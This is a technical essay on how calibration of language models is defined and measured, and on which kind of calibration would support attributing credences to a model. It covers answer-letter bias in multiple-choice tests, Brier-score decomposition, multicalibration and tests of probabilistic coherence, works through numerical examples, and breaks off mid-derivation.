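- Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model has perfect confidence calibration over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.
- They assume that training on text leaves no easy improvements unused. Earlier work proves only a weaker version of this.
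- They argue that the adjustment is easy if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely each meaning is. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first token. They prove that a model with this information (updated as it writes) needs only a small additional computation to make the adjustment, but not that training would find it.

The model does not have to know the right answer for this, only which answers it is likely to give.

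The theory predicts that base models, which are trained only to predict text, are calibrated when they answer directly. It doesn't predict calibration for models trained further with rewards, because that training doesn't minimise the same loss. It also doesn't predict calibration when a model reasons step by step, because the model often can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

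### What they found

Nakkiran and colleagues tested 28 base models and 35 instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions. All were open-weight, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and most came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They took questions from two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA), and ran more than 650 evaluations in all.

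Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Answering in a sentence rather than a word made little difference. The larger models were more accurate but no better calibrated.

Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning in general, but their comparison of three versions of one Mistral model suggests a narrower cause. The version trained only to imitate example answers, which uses the same loss as training on text, was better calibrated than the version that was then also trained on preferences between answers.

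Other studies mostly agree that instruction tuning harms calibration, although they use different readouts. Moore and colleagues found worse calibration in the tuned versions of the models they tested. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports the same result on average across six pairs of models. But in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), tuning made calibration worse in five pairs and better in three.

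Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 sampled answers differed from it. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained small add-ons for five Qwen models to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from a GSM8K question alone. They did this for one-word answers, full sentences and step-by-step reasoning. Where the add-on predicted well, the model tended to be well calibrated. The add-ons predicted poorly for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model's full sentences. This supports the theory, but there are only 15 data points, all from one family of models and one set of problems.

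The result partly provides the explanation that Keeling and Street found missing, because it gives a reason why the distribution of a base model's answers should indicate how likely those answers are to be right. But it does not show that the model has a degree of confidence that causes this distribution. The add-on's success shows only that the distribution is easy to learn from the question, and the model may not already represent it.

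The mechanism also calibrates the model to its training text rather than to the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, because many people write the wrong answers. They also do not expect full-distribution calibration over meanings, because the model would have to learn far more adjustments, too many to learn efficiently from examples.

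### Is this answer right, or will the model get it right?

If a model can give different answers to the same question, its probability of being right has more than one meaning. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes response calibration from capability calibration. Response calibration compares a confidence score with whether one particular answer is right. Capability calibration compares the score with the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the share of its answers that would be right if it answered many times.

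Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in 60 percent of its answers and Sydney in the other 40 percent, and that it has just answered "Sydney". The best possible confidence depends on what it is supposed to predict:

| What the confidence should predict | Best confidence |
|---|---|
| whether this answer, "Sydney", is right | 0 |
| whether a newly drawn answer will be right | 0.6 |
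| whether the most common answer is right | 1 |

Yang and colleagues prove the general version of the first two rows for squared loss. They also show that the average response loss always equals the capability loss plus the variance of the answers' correctness. A confidence of 0.6 has a capability loss of 0 here, but its average response loss is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, which is the variance, 0.6 × 0.4. So response loss penalises even a perfect forecast of how often the model will be right.

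Nakkiran and colleagues tested the last row, which changes how to interpret their finding about reasoning. Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers to a problem agree, and that answer is right. Then 0.6 is too low as a confidence in that answer, but it is exactly the probability that the model's next answer will be right. This is roughly what happened on GSM8K with the base models that reasoned step by step. They were underconfident in their most common answer, but their rate of agreement was a good estimate of their capability.

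Capability calibration as Yang and colleagues define it is stricter than the conditions discussed so far, because it requires confidence to equal expected accuracy on every question. Suppose a model's expected accuracy is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half, and its confidence is always 0.6. This confidence is calibrated in the usual sense, like the constant forecast for the two weather stations. But its capability loss is 0.3² = 0.09, because the confidence is the same for easy and hard questions. The loss therefore measures discrimination as well as calibration.

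To estimate expected accuracy, Yang and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from three models, on seven sets of questions. A single answer was a poor guide to expected accuracy, which ranged from 0 to 1 among the questions that one of the models got wrong on a single try. The researchers also asked the models to state a probability of answering each question correctly. Whether these probabilities were informative depended on the model. Those from gpt-oss-20b had a lower capability loss than random numbers on all seven sets, whereas those from Qwen3-8B had a higher loss than random numbers on three.

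The distinction matters for attributing credences because the two kinds of confidence concern different propositions: that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and that the model will answer the question correctly. A person who knows the capital but tends to misspeak can have different credences in these. A capability-calibrated 0.6 is at best evidence of a credence that the model has about itself.

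### Option "B" is not a class

Many tests of language models are multiple-choice, so they look like classification with the four classes A, B, C and D. Confidence calibration makes sense here because it ignores the letters. But top-label and classwise calibration group the cases by letter, and the letters have no fixed meaning. "B" may stand for "Canberra" in one question and "1912" in the next.

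Suppose a model picks B with a probability of 0.7 on 100 questions and is right 80 times, and picks D with the same probability on another 100 and is right 60 times. It is right 70 percent of the time overall, so it is confidence-calibrated, but its top-label error is 0.1. If the labels were diseases, this would matter to anyone diagnosed with D. Here it means only that the model picks the last option too readily. It doesn't show which subjects the model is overconfident about, because the questions with the answer D have no subject in common.

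Top-label calibration differs from confidence calibration here only in taking account of the letter of the model's answer. Suppose the examiner shuffles the options at random and the model's probabilities depend only on what the options say. The letter of the model's answer is then random too, so the answers labelled B and those labelled D are each a random sample of all its answers. With enough questions, they are right equally often at any given score, and the two kinds of calibration coincide. If the two differ by more than chance in a shuffled test, the model must be sensitive to letters or positions.

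Such sensitivity is common. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system answered D to 22 of 50 questions and A to only eight, although the right answers were probably spread about evenly. D was also the last option, so a single order could not show whether the letter or the position was responsible. Researchers disagree about which matters more. *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that the letter does, while *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered more on its legal questions. The bias also varies between models. In *SCOPE* (2025), some older models were biased toward the first option and others toward the last, and *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found models that were biased against D.

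Without shuffling, even full-distribution calibration over letters can be useless for attributing credences. Suppose the right answer is C in 40 percent of a test's questions and A, B and D in 20 percent each. A model that ignores the questions and always predicts (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2) is perfectly calibrated. It gives "Canberra" 0.4 as option C, but 0.2 if the examiner moves it to A. Neither number is plausibly the model's credence that Canberra is the capital. The model is calibrated only because its prediction matches how often the examiner makes each letter the right answer. Some question writers do favor certain letters. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), language models that write multiple-choice questions seldom make D the right answer.

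### Grouping by something that keeps its meaning

One remedy is to pool the propositions and ignore the option letters. A thousand four-option questions contain 4,000 propositions, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia". Of those with a probability of 0.1, 10 percent should be true. Unlike confidence calibration, this also tests the options that the model did not pick. The 4,000 outcomes are not independent, because exactly one option per question is right, so error bars should be calculated with each question as a unit.

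Pooling the propositions allows errors to cancel, as it does for a classifier's top answer. Researchers can detect this by grouping the propositions by something that means the same in every question, such as the subject. A model that is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about history would fail this check, whatever the order of the options.

It also helps to present each question with its options in several orders and average each option's probability. *PageRecall* used three orders and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 0.854 to 0.902 on a small set of questions by correcting just two answers. For commercial models that return only text, *GYROval* describes reordering as the only workable remedy.

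Answers can also be identified by the rank of their scores instead of by letter. The calibration lens for the two highest scores, for example, ignores letters, so it also works for open-ended questions, where answers are grouped by meaning and each question has its own classes.

Finally, researchers can turn each option into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" The proposition still changes from question to question, but "yes" always affirms it and "no" always denies it. Top-label calibration can therefore reveal a bias toward "yes". Like the forecaster who overstated the chance of rain, a model with this bias can have confidence calibration, but it will not have top-label calibration. However, because each option is a separate question, the probabilities for the four options may not add up to 1, as with recalibrating one class at a time.

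## What even full-distribution calibration leaves untested

A model with full-distribution calibration passes every test described so far. It can still assign every input the same probabilities, err in opposite directions on different kinds of input, and give contradictory answers to related questions.

### Calibrated but uninformative

A model that answers 60 percent of a set of questions correctly and always reports a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, as Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. But its constant score has no discrimination, like the rain forecast of 25 percent every morning. A whole vector, such as the (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2) that one model gave to every multiple-choice question, can be just as uninformative and still have full-distribution calibration.

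Now compare the constant 0.6 with a second set of scores for the same answers. These scores are 0.9 on half the questions, where the model is right 90 percent of the time, and 0.3 on the other half, where it is right 30 percent of the time. Both sets are calibrated, but the second is clearly more useful. The Brier score captures the difference. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The two scores are

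constant: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

varied: 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²) + 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.15.

In general, let r(q) be the share of right answers among those with score q, and let r be the overall share. The Brier score is then

E (q − r(q))² + r(1 − r) − Var r(q).

The first term is the squared calibration error, which is 0 for both sets of scores. The middle term depends only on the model's accuracy and is 0.24 for both. The last term measures how much accuracy varies with the score. It is 0 for the constant score and 0.3² = 0.09 for the varied ones, which accounts for the whole difference.

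You can't tell from a Brier score alone whether it is poor because of bad calibration or lack of information. Scores of 0.6 and 0 for the two halves, instead of 0.9 and 0.3, would separate the easy questions from the hard ones just as well. But each would be 0.3 too low, and the Brier score would again be 0.24.

Researchers often measure discrimination separately with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose there are 100 questions in each half. The model gives 90 right and 10 wrong answers with a score of 0.9, and 30 right and 70 wrong ones with a score of 0.3. Pairing each of the 120 right answers with each of the 80 wrong ones gives 9,600 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 90 × 70 = 6,300 of them, and 3,000 are ties, so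 the AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500)/9,600, or about 0.81. The constant score has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It would still be 0.81 if the model used 0.51 and 0.50 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, even though the new scores would be badly miscalibrated.

Even a calibrated model that discriminates well can be wrong about every kind of input. *Beyond calibration* (2022) warns against assuming that a calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy gives the true probabilities. Here is an invented example with four equally common kinds of input:

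| Kind of input | Score | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| d | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The model is calibrated because the event happens after 80 percent of its scores of 0.8 and 20 percent of its scores of 0.2. Its scores are always on the same side of 0.5 as the true probabilities, so no other model can guess the outcome correctly more often from the same inputs. But every score differs from the true probability by 0.2. The model's Brier score is 0.16, whereas the true probabilities would get 0.12. The difference of 0.04 is called the grouping loss because it arises when inputs with different probabilities share a score.

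### Opposite errors in different groups

Grouping loss matters most when users can tell the groups apart. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) give a striking example in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. They estimated how likely the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, were to be right, and they corrected these estimates for each topic. Among answers about computer security with an estimate between 70 and 80 percent, the estimates looked well calibrated. Fedorova and colleagues then divided these answers according to the reasoning that the model had written before answering:

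| Answers | Average estimate | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| all | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| reasoning considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| all others | 76.4% | 90.6% |

Anyone who read the reasoning could have known that the estimate was much too high for some answers and too low for others. Fedorova and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it is probably more extreme than most. Across four sets of questions, correcting the estimates for both topics and features of the reasoning gave Brier scores 4.5 to 15 percent lower than correcting for topics alone.

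Calibration also varies with language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared eight families of language models in over 100 languages and found that calibration differed systematically between English and other languages. Llama 3, for example, was calibrated only in English, while Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in every language. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found that calibration errors depend on how popular the subject of a question is.

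### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* as a condition of fairness. For two outcomes, a model is multicalibrated with respect to a collection of groups if

P(Y = 1 | h(X) = q, X is in S) = q

for every score q and every group S in the collection. The groups may overlap. In practice, researchers allow small deviations and leave out very small groups.

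Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts whether people will repay a loan. Suppose half the people in a community have a 70 percent chance of repaying and the other half have a 10 percent chance. If the bank gives everyone in the community a score of 0.4, the scores are calibrated for the community as a whole, but the reliable half may be refused loans they would probably repay. If the bank can identify this half from its data, a multicalibrated model has to give them a score of 0.7.

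A model can be made multicalibrated step by step. Each step finds a group and a score where the prediction differs from the actual frequency, then replaces the score with that frequency for that group. For example, the rain model forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain at both weather stations, but it rains on 50 percent of days on the coast and 10 percent inland. Changing the coastal forecasts to 50 percent lowers the Brier score by the squared gap times the share of days affected, or 0.2² × 0.5 = 0.02. Changing the inland forecasts to 10 percent lowers it by another 0.02, from 0.19 to 0.17. Because the Brier score can't fall below 0, the procedure must eventually stop if it skips corrections that would lower it by less than some fixed amount.

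Top-label calibration is a simple case of the same idea, with one group for each predicted label. At the other extreme, every input could be its own group. Multicalibration would then require the true probability for each input, which nobody can learn from a limited sample without further assumptions. Calling a model multicalibrated therefore means little unless you specify the groups. The computer security estimates show why, since Fedorova and colleagues had already corrected them for topics.

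### Groups that no forecaster could pass

Some groups don't give a fair test of calibration. To show that a calibrated model can be miscalibrated on part of its test set, Matta and colleagues select the questions it answered incorrectly. Any confidence above 0 in those answers is too high, but any forecaster who is ever uncertain would fail the same kind of test. If we look only at dry days, every forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain was too high, however good the forecaster.

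To illustrate the problem, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider a forecaster who covers two cities for ten days. The forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain every day in one city, where it rains on eight days, and 20 percent every day in the other, where it rains on two. The mayor of the rainier city complains that her sunny days were just as sunny as the other city's but were given a much higher chance of rain. The complaint is unreasonable because the forecaster could not have known in advance which days would be sunny.

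For the same reason, *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns against judging forecasts only by the cases in which something extreme happened. When outcomes are hard to predict, judging forecasts this way discredits even the most skilful forecasters. Grouping cases by the forecast avoids this problem.

A group is fair if the forecaster could have identified it before knowing the outcome. Topics and languages qualify, and so do features of the model's reasoning, since the reasoning is complete before anyone grades the answer. Matta and colleagues are right that a calibrated model can be miscalibrated on such groups, though their example doesn't show it. They also mention grouping questions by difficulty, which is fair if difficulty means, say, how often other people or models fail, but not if it means that this model got the question wrong.

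### Three readouts and the laws of probability

Calibration tests usually check one kind of question at a time. A classifier's probabilities for cat, dog and toad add up to 1 by construction, but a model that answers separate questions can give probabilities that don't fit together, such as 0.7 for rain tomorrow and 0.6 for no rain. Anyone who bought a ticket on each outcome at these prices would be certain to lose money, as in the earlier example of incoherent credences.

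Matta and colleagues tested how far a language model's probabilities obey the laws of probability. They used three requirements:

- The probabilities of all the different answers to a question should add up to 1.
- The probability of answering a two-step question correctly should be the probability of getting the first step right times the probability of then getting the second step right.
- If one answer can be right only if another is, the first should not be more probable.

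They tested Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight model that reasons before answering, with three readouts: the probability it states, the probability it gives to "True" when checking a proposed answer, and the agreement among 16 sampled answers. They measured calibration and the sums of probabilities on 1,500 short factual questions from SimpleQA, and tested the other two requirements on two-step questions from MuSiQue.

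Agreement among samples had a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.251, and the other two readouts had errors of 0.700 and 0.778. Agreement also discriminated much better, with an AUROC of 0.825 against 0.559 and 0.596. Even the smallest of these calibration errors is large, so Matta and colleagues' main experiment does not give an example of a model that is calibrated but incoherent. They nevertheless write that such readouts break the laws of probability "despite appearing well-calibrated".

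Summing a model's probabilities for the different answers to a question does reveal some clear incoherence. The sum differed from 1 by 5.055 on average for the stated probabilities and by 4.132 for the true-or-false check. This can happen if, for example, the model gives six incompatible answers to the same question and assigns each a probability near 1. The true-or-false result is stronger evidence of incoherence, because that check presents the proposed answer without the reasoning, whereas the model states each probability just after reasoning its way to that particular answer. Agreement among samples always gives a sum of 1, because each answer's probability is its share of the samples.

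### Are 31 percent of the answers incoherent?

Matta and colleagues' most prominent result is that agreement among samples violates the third requirement on 31 percent of questions. They compare the model's confidence in its answer to a two-step question with its confidence in its answer to the second step after they tell it the correct answer to the first. They argue that the second task is strictly easier, so a coherent model should never be less confident on it.

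This is a mistake, because the model may have expected a different answer to the first step. Suppose the question is "In which country was the director of this film born?" The model gives a probability of 0.7 to the director being Anna, who it is sure was born in France. It gives 0.3 to Ben, who it thinks is equally likely to have been born in France or Belgium. Its probability for France is then

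0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

If the researcher now tells the model that the director is Ben, its highest probability for any country falls to 0.5. Matta and colleagues would count this as a violation, but the probabilities are coherent. The new information rules out Anna, the model's best guess for the director, and the model is less certain about the country given Ben than given Anna.

Their test of the product rule has the same flaw. It would require the model's probability for France to be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, because it counts only the case in which the director is Ben. So coherent answers could also account for part of the average deviation of 0.257 that they report for agreement among samples.

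A limit on how far a coherent model's confidence can fall would make the test fairer. Let g be its probability for the correct answer to the first step, and s its confidence in its answer to the second step once it knows the first. Even if it was certain of its final answer in every other case, its original confidence was at most gs + (1 − g). So its confidence can fall by at most

gs + (1 − g) − s = (1 − g)(1 − s).

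In the example this is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which equals the fall from 0.85 to 0.5. A larger fall would show real incoherence. Matta and colleagues could check for one, because they estimated both g and s for their test of the product rule.

Chance also produces some violations. With 16 samples and a true share of 0.7, the measured share has a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the true confidence were the same for both questions, the measured confidence would be higher for the two-step answer almost half the time. The 31 percent apparently includes all such differences, however small.

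A low rate of violations would be hard to interpret too. Matta and colleagues report a rate of only 4.9 percent for the readouts whose values are nearly all close to 0 or 1. They rightly see this as an artefact, since even a model that always gives 1 satisfies the product rule (1 = 1 × 1). They also note that a real violation could mean either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the readout does not reflect them.

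### A statement and its negation

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) use a simpler test that avoids the problem with two-step questions. They took 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which is correct. For 100 of them, the label describes whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For the other 60, it describes whether passages from a medical study support a positive, negative or inconclusive answer to a research question. For each label X, they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which gave 480 pairs of questions. The probabilities for the two questions in each pair should add up to 1.

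They tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, and two readouts of the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model and readout | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average of the sum minus 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | −0.264 | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |
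| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | +0.054 | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |

Jev was the most coherent, but its violations were still about five times as large as random variation between repeated requests would produce. Its three probabilities for "the label is X", one for each label, added up to 1.14 on average.

The two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B err in opposite directions. With the first-token readout, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 41 percent of pairs, but with stated probabilities it more often accepted both. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence is partly a property of the readout. Some of the incoherence may also come from the wording. When they replaced "not X" with "either Y or Z", which means the same here, Jev's probability changed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its violations for a statement and its negation.

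Probabilities taken from inside a model may be more coherent. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They did this for 12 language models and three kinds of statements, including conditional ones such as "Given x, P". The probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but making them coherent typically took an adjustment of only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the kind of statement. This measure isn't directly comparable with Li and colleagues' measure. The probes also learned from labels that follow logical rules, so some of the coherence may come from the probes rather than from the language models.

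### When incoherence is also miscalibration

Coherence and calibration are different properties, but they overlap. If a model is calibrated, its average probability for an event equals the event's frequency. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so "the label is X" is true in exactly one third of cases when we count all three labels, and "the label is not X" is true in two thirds. Li and colleagues could therefore detect miscalibration without knowing which labels were correct:

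| Question | True share | Jev's average error | Qwen3.8-27B, first token | Qwen3.8-27B, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 1/3 | +0.047 | −0.095 | +0.009 |
| Is the label not X? | 2/3 | +0.007 | −0.169 | +0.046 |

For each readout, the two errors add up to the average excess or shortfall in the sums, apart from rounding, so the systematic part of the incoherence is also a calibration error. The table shows that this error arises for Jev because it overestimates the probability of single labels, and for Qwen3.8-27B mainly because its stated probabilities for negations are too high.

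A calibration test could easily miss Jev's error. When Li and colleagues asked Jev to choose among all three labels at once, its probabilities always added up to 1, so they averaged 1/3, as they should. Even if these probabilities had full-distribution calibration, Jev's yes-or-no answers might not be calibrated. For the same label, the probabilities from the two formats differed by 0.091 on average.

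Incoherence can average out when its direction varies from item to item. The sums of the stated probabilities were off by 0.122 on average, but the average excess was only 0.054 because some sums were too high and others too low.

### What incoherence proves about calibration

In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) works out how much can be proved in general. A label-free certificate is a lower bound on a model's calibration error that researchers can compute without knowing any of the right answers.

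A forecaster's answers to two questions can each be calibrated even when they are incoherent together. Suppose it rains on half the days, and a forecaster gives rain a probability of 1 on those days and 0 on the others. Asked for the probability of no rain, the same forecaster says 0.5 every day. Both sets of answers are calibrated, but the two probabilities add up to 1.5 on rainy days and 0.5 on dry days, instead of 1.

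This is possible only because we checked each question separately. If we group the days by both answers, the forecaster is no longer calibrated. On days when the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0 and no rain a probability of 0.5, it never rains, so the 0.5 should be 1. Calibration on all the answers together would imply coherence, because the frequencies of rain and no rain within each group must add up to 1.

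Kato derives the bounds by imagining a bettor who trades tickets that pay $100 if they win, at prices set by the model's probabilities. If the probabilities are calibrated, tickets that cost $70 win 70 percent of the time, so a bettor who knows only a ticket's price can't expect to make money by buying or selling it. If such a bettor makes a profit on average even when every outcome is as bad for them as possible, the probabilities must be miscalibrated.

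Here is Kato's example of four equally common pairs of answers, applied to rain. The bettor may buy or sell at most one ticket of each kind. The last two columns show the profit that they can guarantee on each day with the best strategy:

| Probability of rain | Probability of no rain | Bettor sees each price separately | Bettor sees both prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | $0 | $50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | $0 | $50 |
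| 0 | 0.75 | $25 | $25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | $25 | $25 |
| average | | $12.50 | $37.50 |

On a day of the third kind, the bettor buys both tickets for $75, and one of them pays $100. On a day of the first kind, both tickets together cost $50, so the bettor should buy them. On a day of the second kind, they cost $150, so the bettor should sell them. But a bettor who looks only at the price of the "no rain" ticket sees $50 on both kinds of day and cannot tell whether to buy or sell it.

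Dividing by 2, the number of questions, and by $100 gives lower bounds on the average calibration error of the two questions. The error is at least 0.0625 if we check each question separately, and at least 0.1875 if we group the days by both answers. An audit that reported the average incoherence as the calibration error would give 0.1875, three times the lower bound for questions checked separately. An audit that looked only at averages would find nothing wrong, because the average probabilities of rain and no rain are both 0.5.

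A certificate can't show which question has the wrong probability. If a model always gives 0.8 to "rain" and 0.8 to "no rain", the errors of the two probabilities add up to at least 0.6. But "rain" could be exactly right and "no rain" off by 0.6, or the reverse. Li and colleagues could go further only because they combined the questions about all three labels, which fixed the true share at one third. Even they could not tell from this which label had the wrong probability.

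Kato computed certificates for four models on two collections of texts to be sorted by topic. One of the eight combinations failed a pilot test, and the other seven all had positive certificates, ranging from 0.029 for Jev on news articles to 0.194 for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on encyclopedia entries. Each certificate is a lower bound on the average calibration error over a fixed set of related questions, and all seven bounds hold together with 95 percent confidence. The bettor's stakes had to change gradually with the price, because otherwise a tiny change in the model's answers could make the bound jump, just as it can make the true calibration error jump.

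A certificate of 0 means only that the answers do not prove miscalibration. A model could give coherent answers that are all badly wrong, and comparing the answers with one another would not reveal the errors.

### Coherent but wrong or uninformative

In a desert where it rains on 1 percent of days, a forecaster who gives a 90 percent chance of rain and a 10 percent chance of no rain every day is coherent. Nobody could sell this forecaster a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but anyone who knows the climate could make money betting against them. Coherent answers can also be uninformative. Li and colleagues point out that a model could pass all their tests by giving 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every negation, whatever the item.

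Training for coherence can produce such models. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained language models to avoid probabilities that would let a bettor make a guaranteed profit. Training on this goal alone made answers to statements and their negations far more coherent, but in half of the runs the model ended up giving uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term solved this without reducing task accuracy. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, had incoherence close to 0 but was also almost totally confident on most items, so Dragonevskiy attributes part of its coherence to unfounded confidence.

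Making answers coherent can worsen calibration. The forecaster who is always right about rain but gives 0.5 to "no rain" every day answers 0 and 0.5 on dry days, and the closest coherent answers are 0.25 and 0.75. On rainy days the answers are 1 and 0.5, and the closest coherent ones are 0.75 and 0.25. Switching to the coherent answers improves the Brier score, summed over both answers, from 0.25 to 0.125. But it now never rains when the forecast chance of rain is 25 percent and always rains when it is 75 percent, so the calibration error for each question rises from 0 to 0.25.

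## Which notion an attribution of credence requires

Suppose a researcher claims that a language model has a credence of 0.7 that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and offers the model's calibration as evidence. The kind of calibration that would support the claim depends on whether the claim covers only the answer the model gave, each possible answer separately, the whole set of probabilities, or the decisions that people base on them. Each of these options has an argument in its favor, as does the view that credences don't require calibration at all.

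### Only the answer that the model gives

The argument for testing only the top answer goes like this:

1. An attribution of credence describes how confident a model is in what it reports.
2. When a model answers a question, it reports one answer.
3. So the attribution requires only that the model's top answers are right as often as their scores indicate.

For some uses, only confidence calibration matters. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe someone who either reports the model's answer or says "I don't know". They lose no points for a right answer, 1 point for a wrong one and, say, 0.25 points for "I don't know", so they should report an answer only if its score is above 0.75. Given 100 answers with a score of 0.9 and 100 with a score of 0.6, they expect to lose 10 points by reporting the first group and 25 points by saying "I don't know"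 for the second. Zhao and colleagues prove that such expectations are correct on average, whatever the penalty for "I don't know", if and only if the model has confidence calibration.

One objection to requiring only confidence calibration is that a credence in one answer constrains the credences in its rivals. If the model's credence in Canberra is 0.7, its credences in Sydney, Melbourne and all other cities can add up to at most 0.3. A defender can reply that confidence calibration also tests this total, because if 70 percent of the answers with a score of 0.7 are right, some rival is right in the other 30 percent of cases. Someone who attributes only a credence in Canberra makes no claim about how the model divides the remaining 0.3.

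This reply works for such a narrow claim, but people usually attribute credences to explain or predict behaviour, and for that the credences in the other answers matter too. Suppose Amy is half confident that her package is on the porch. When she finds the porch empty, she will call the delivery company if she thinks the package is probably lost and wait if she thinks it is probably late. Her credence of 0.5 in the top answer isn't enough to predict which she will do, because that depends on how she divides the rest of her credence between lost and late.

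The argument also fits top-label calibration better than confidence calibration. The attributed credence is in a specific proposition, such as that this patient has disease 1, whereas confidence calibration concerns the proposition that the model's answer is right, whatever that answer is.

### One proposition at a time

Credences are attitudes to propositions, and a classifier assigns a number to every class, not just the top one. If the 0.78 for "cat" is a credence, then presumably the 0.10 for "toad" is too. Both numbers should then match the frequencies, as classwise calibration requires.

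The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives a good reason to keep the propositions apart. In an example from van Fraassen (1983), *Calibration*, a forecaster answers the same three questions on each of 100 days:

| Proposition | Forecast | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.3 | 0 |
| rain or snow | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| rain, snow or hail | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If we pool all 300 forecasts, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Of the 200 forecasts of 0.3, 60 (30 percent) come true, as do half of the forecasts of 0.5. But the forecaster gives "rain, snow or hail" a lower probability than "rain or snow", which makes no sense, because "rain, snow or hail" is true whenever "rain or snow" is. Checking each proposition separately shows that two of the three forecasts are wrong.

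But "cat or dog" is a proposition too, and a model can be calibrated for cats and for dogs but not for "cat or dog". Anyone who defends classwise calibration because credences concern propositions should therefore require calibration for every group of classes. With L classes, there are 2^(L − 1) − 1 yes-or-no questions about such groups, counting a question and its opposite as one. That is 3 for three classes, 7 for four, 511 for ten, and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100.

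Gopalan and colleagues call this requirement subset calibration. One strict version involves checking, for every group of classes, all the cases in which the group's total probability exceeds some threshold. They show that this check is as hard as a learning problem for which computer scientists believe no fast algorithm exists, so computing time is an obstacle as well as a lack of data.

Researchers can avoid the difficulty by testing only the propositions they want to attribute credences in. If they claim that a model has credences about whether a picture shows an animal, they can use a calibration lens that records only whether it shows one. This is sensible, but the required test then depends on which credences they attribute, and classwise calibration is the right test only for claims about single classes.

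### The whole set of credences

A credence function assigns a credence to every proposition that we can build from the classes. It also determines conditional credences, such as how confident the model is that a patient has disease 1 on the supposition that disease 3 is ruled out. This leads to a more demanding argument:

1. Someone who attributes a credence function to a model attributes all of these credences together.
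2. They license bets on several answers at once, and bets that are called off if a particular answer is ruled out.
3. Only full-distribution calibration ensures that all these bets are fair, on average, at the prices the model's probabilities imply.
4. So the attribution requires full-distribution calibration.

The classwise-calibrated model that implied a price of $25 for a ticket worth $50 supports the third premise. Zhao and colleagues support it in general by proving that a model has full-distribution calibration if and only if its expected losses are correct for every possible decision problem. To see why, take all the cases with the prediction q, and let f_k be the frequency of class k among them. If action a causes a loss of ℓ(k, a) when the true class is k, the expected and actual average losses are

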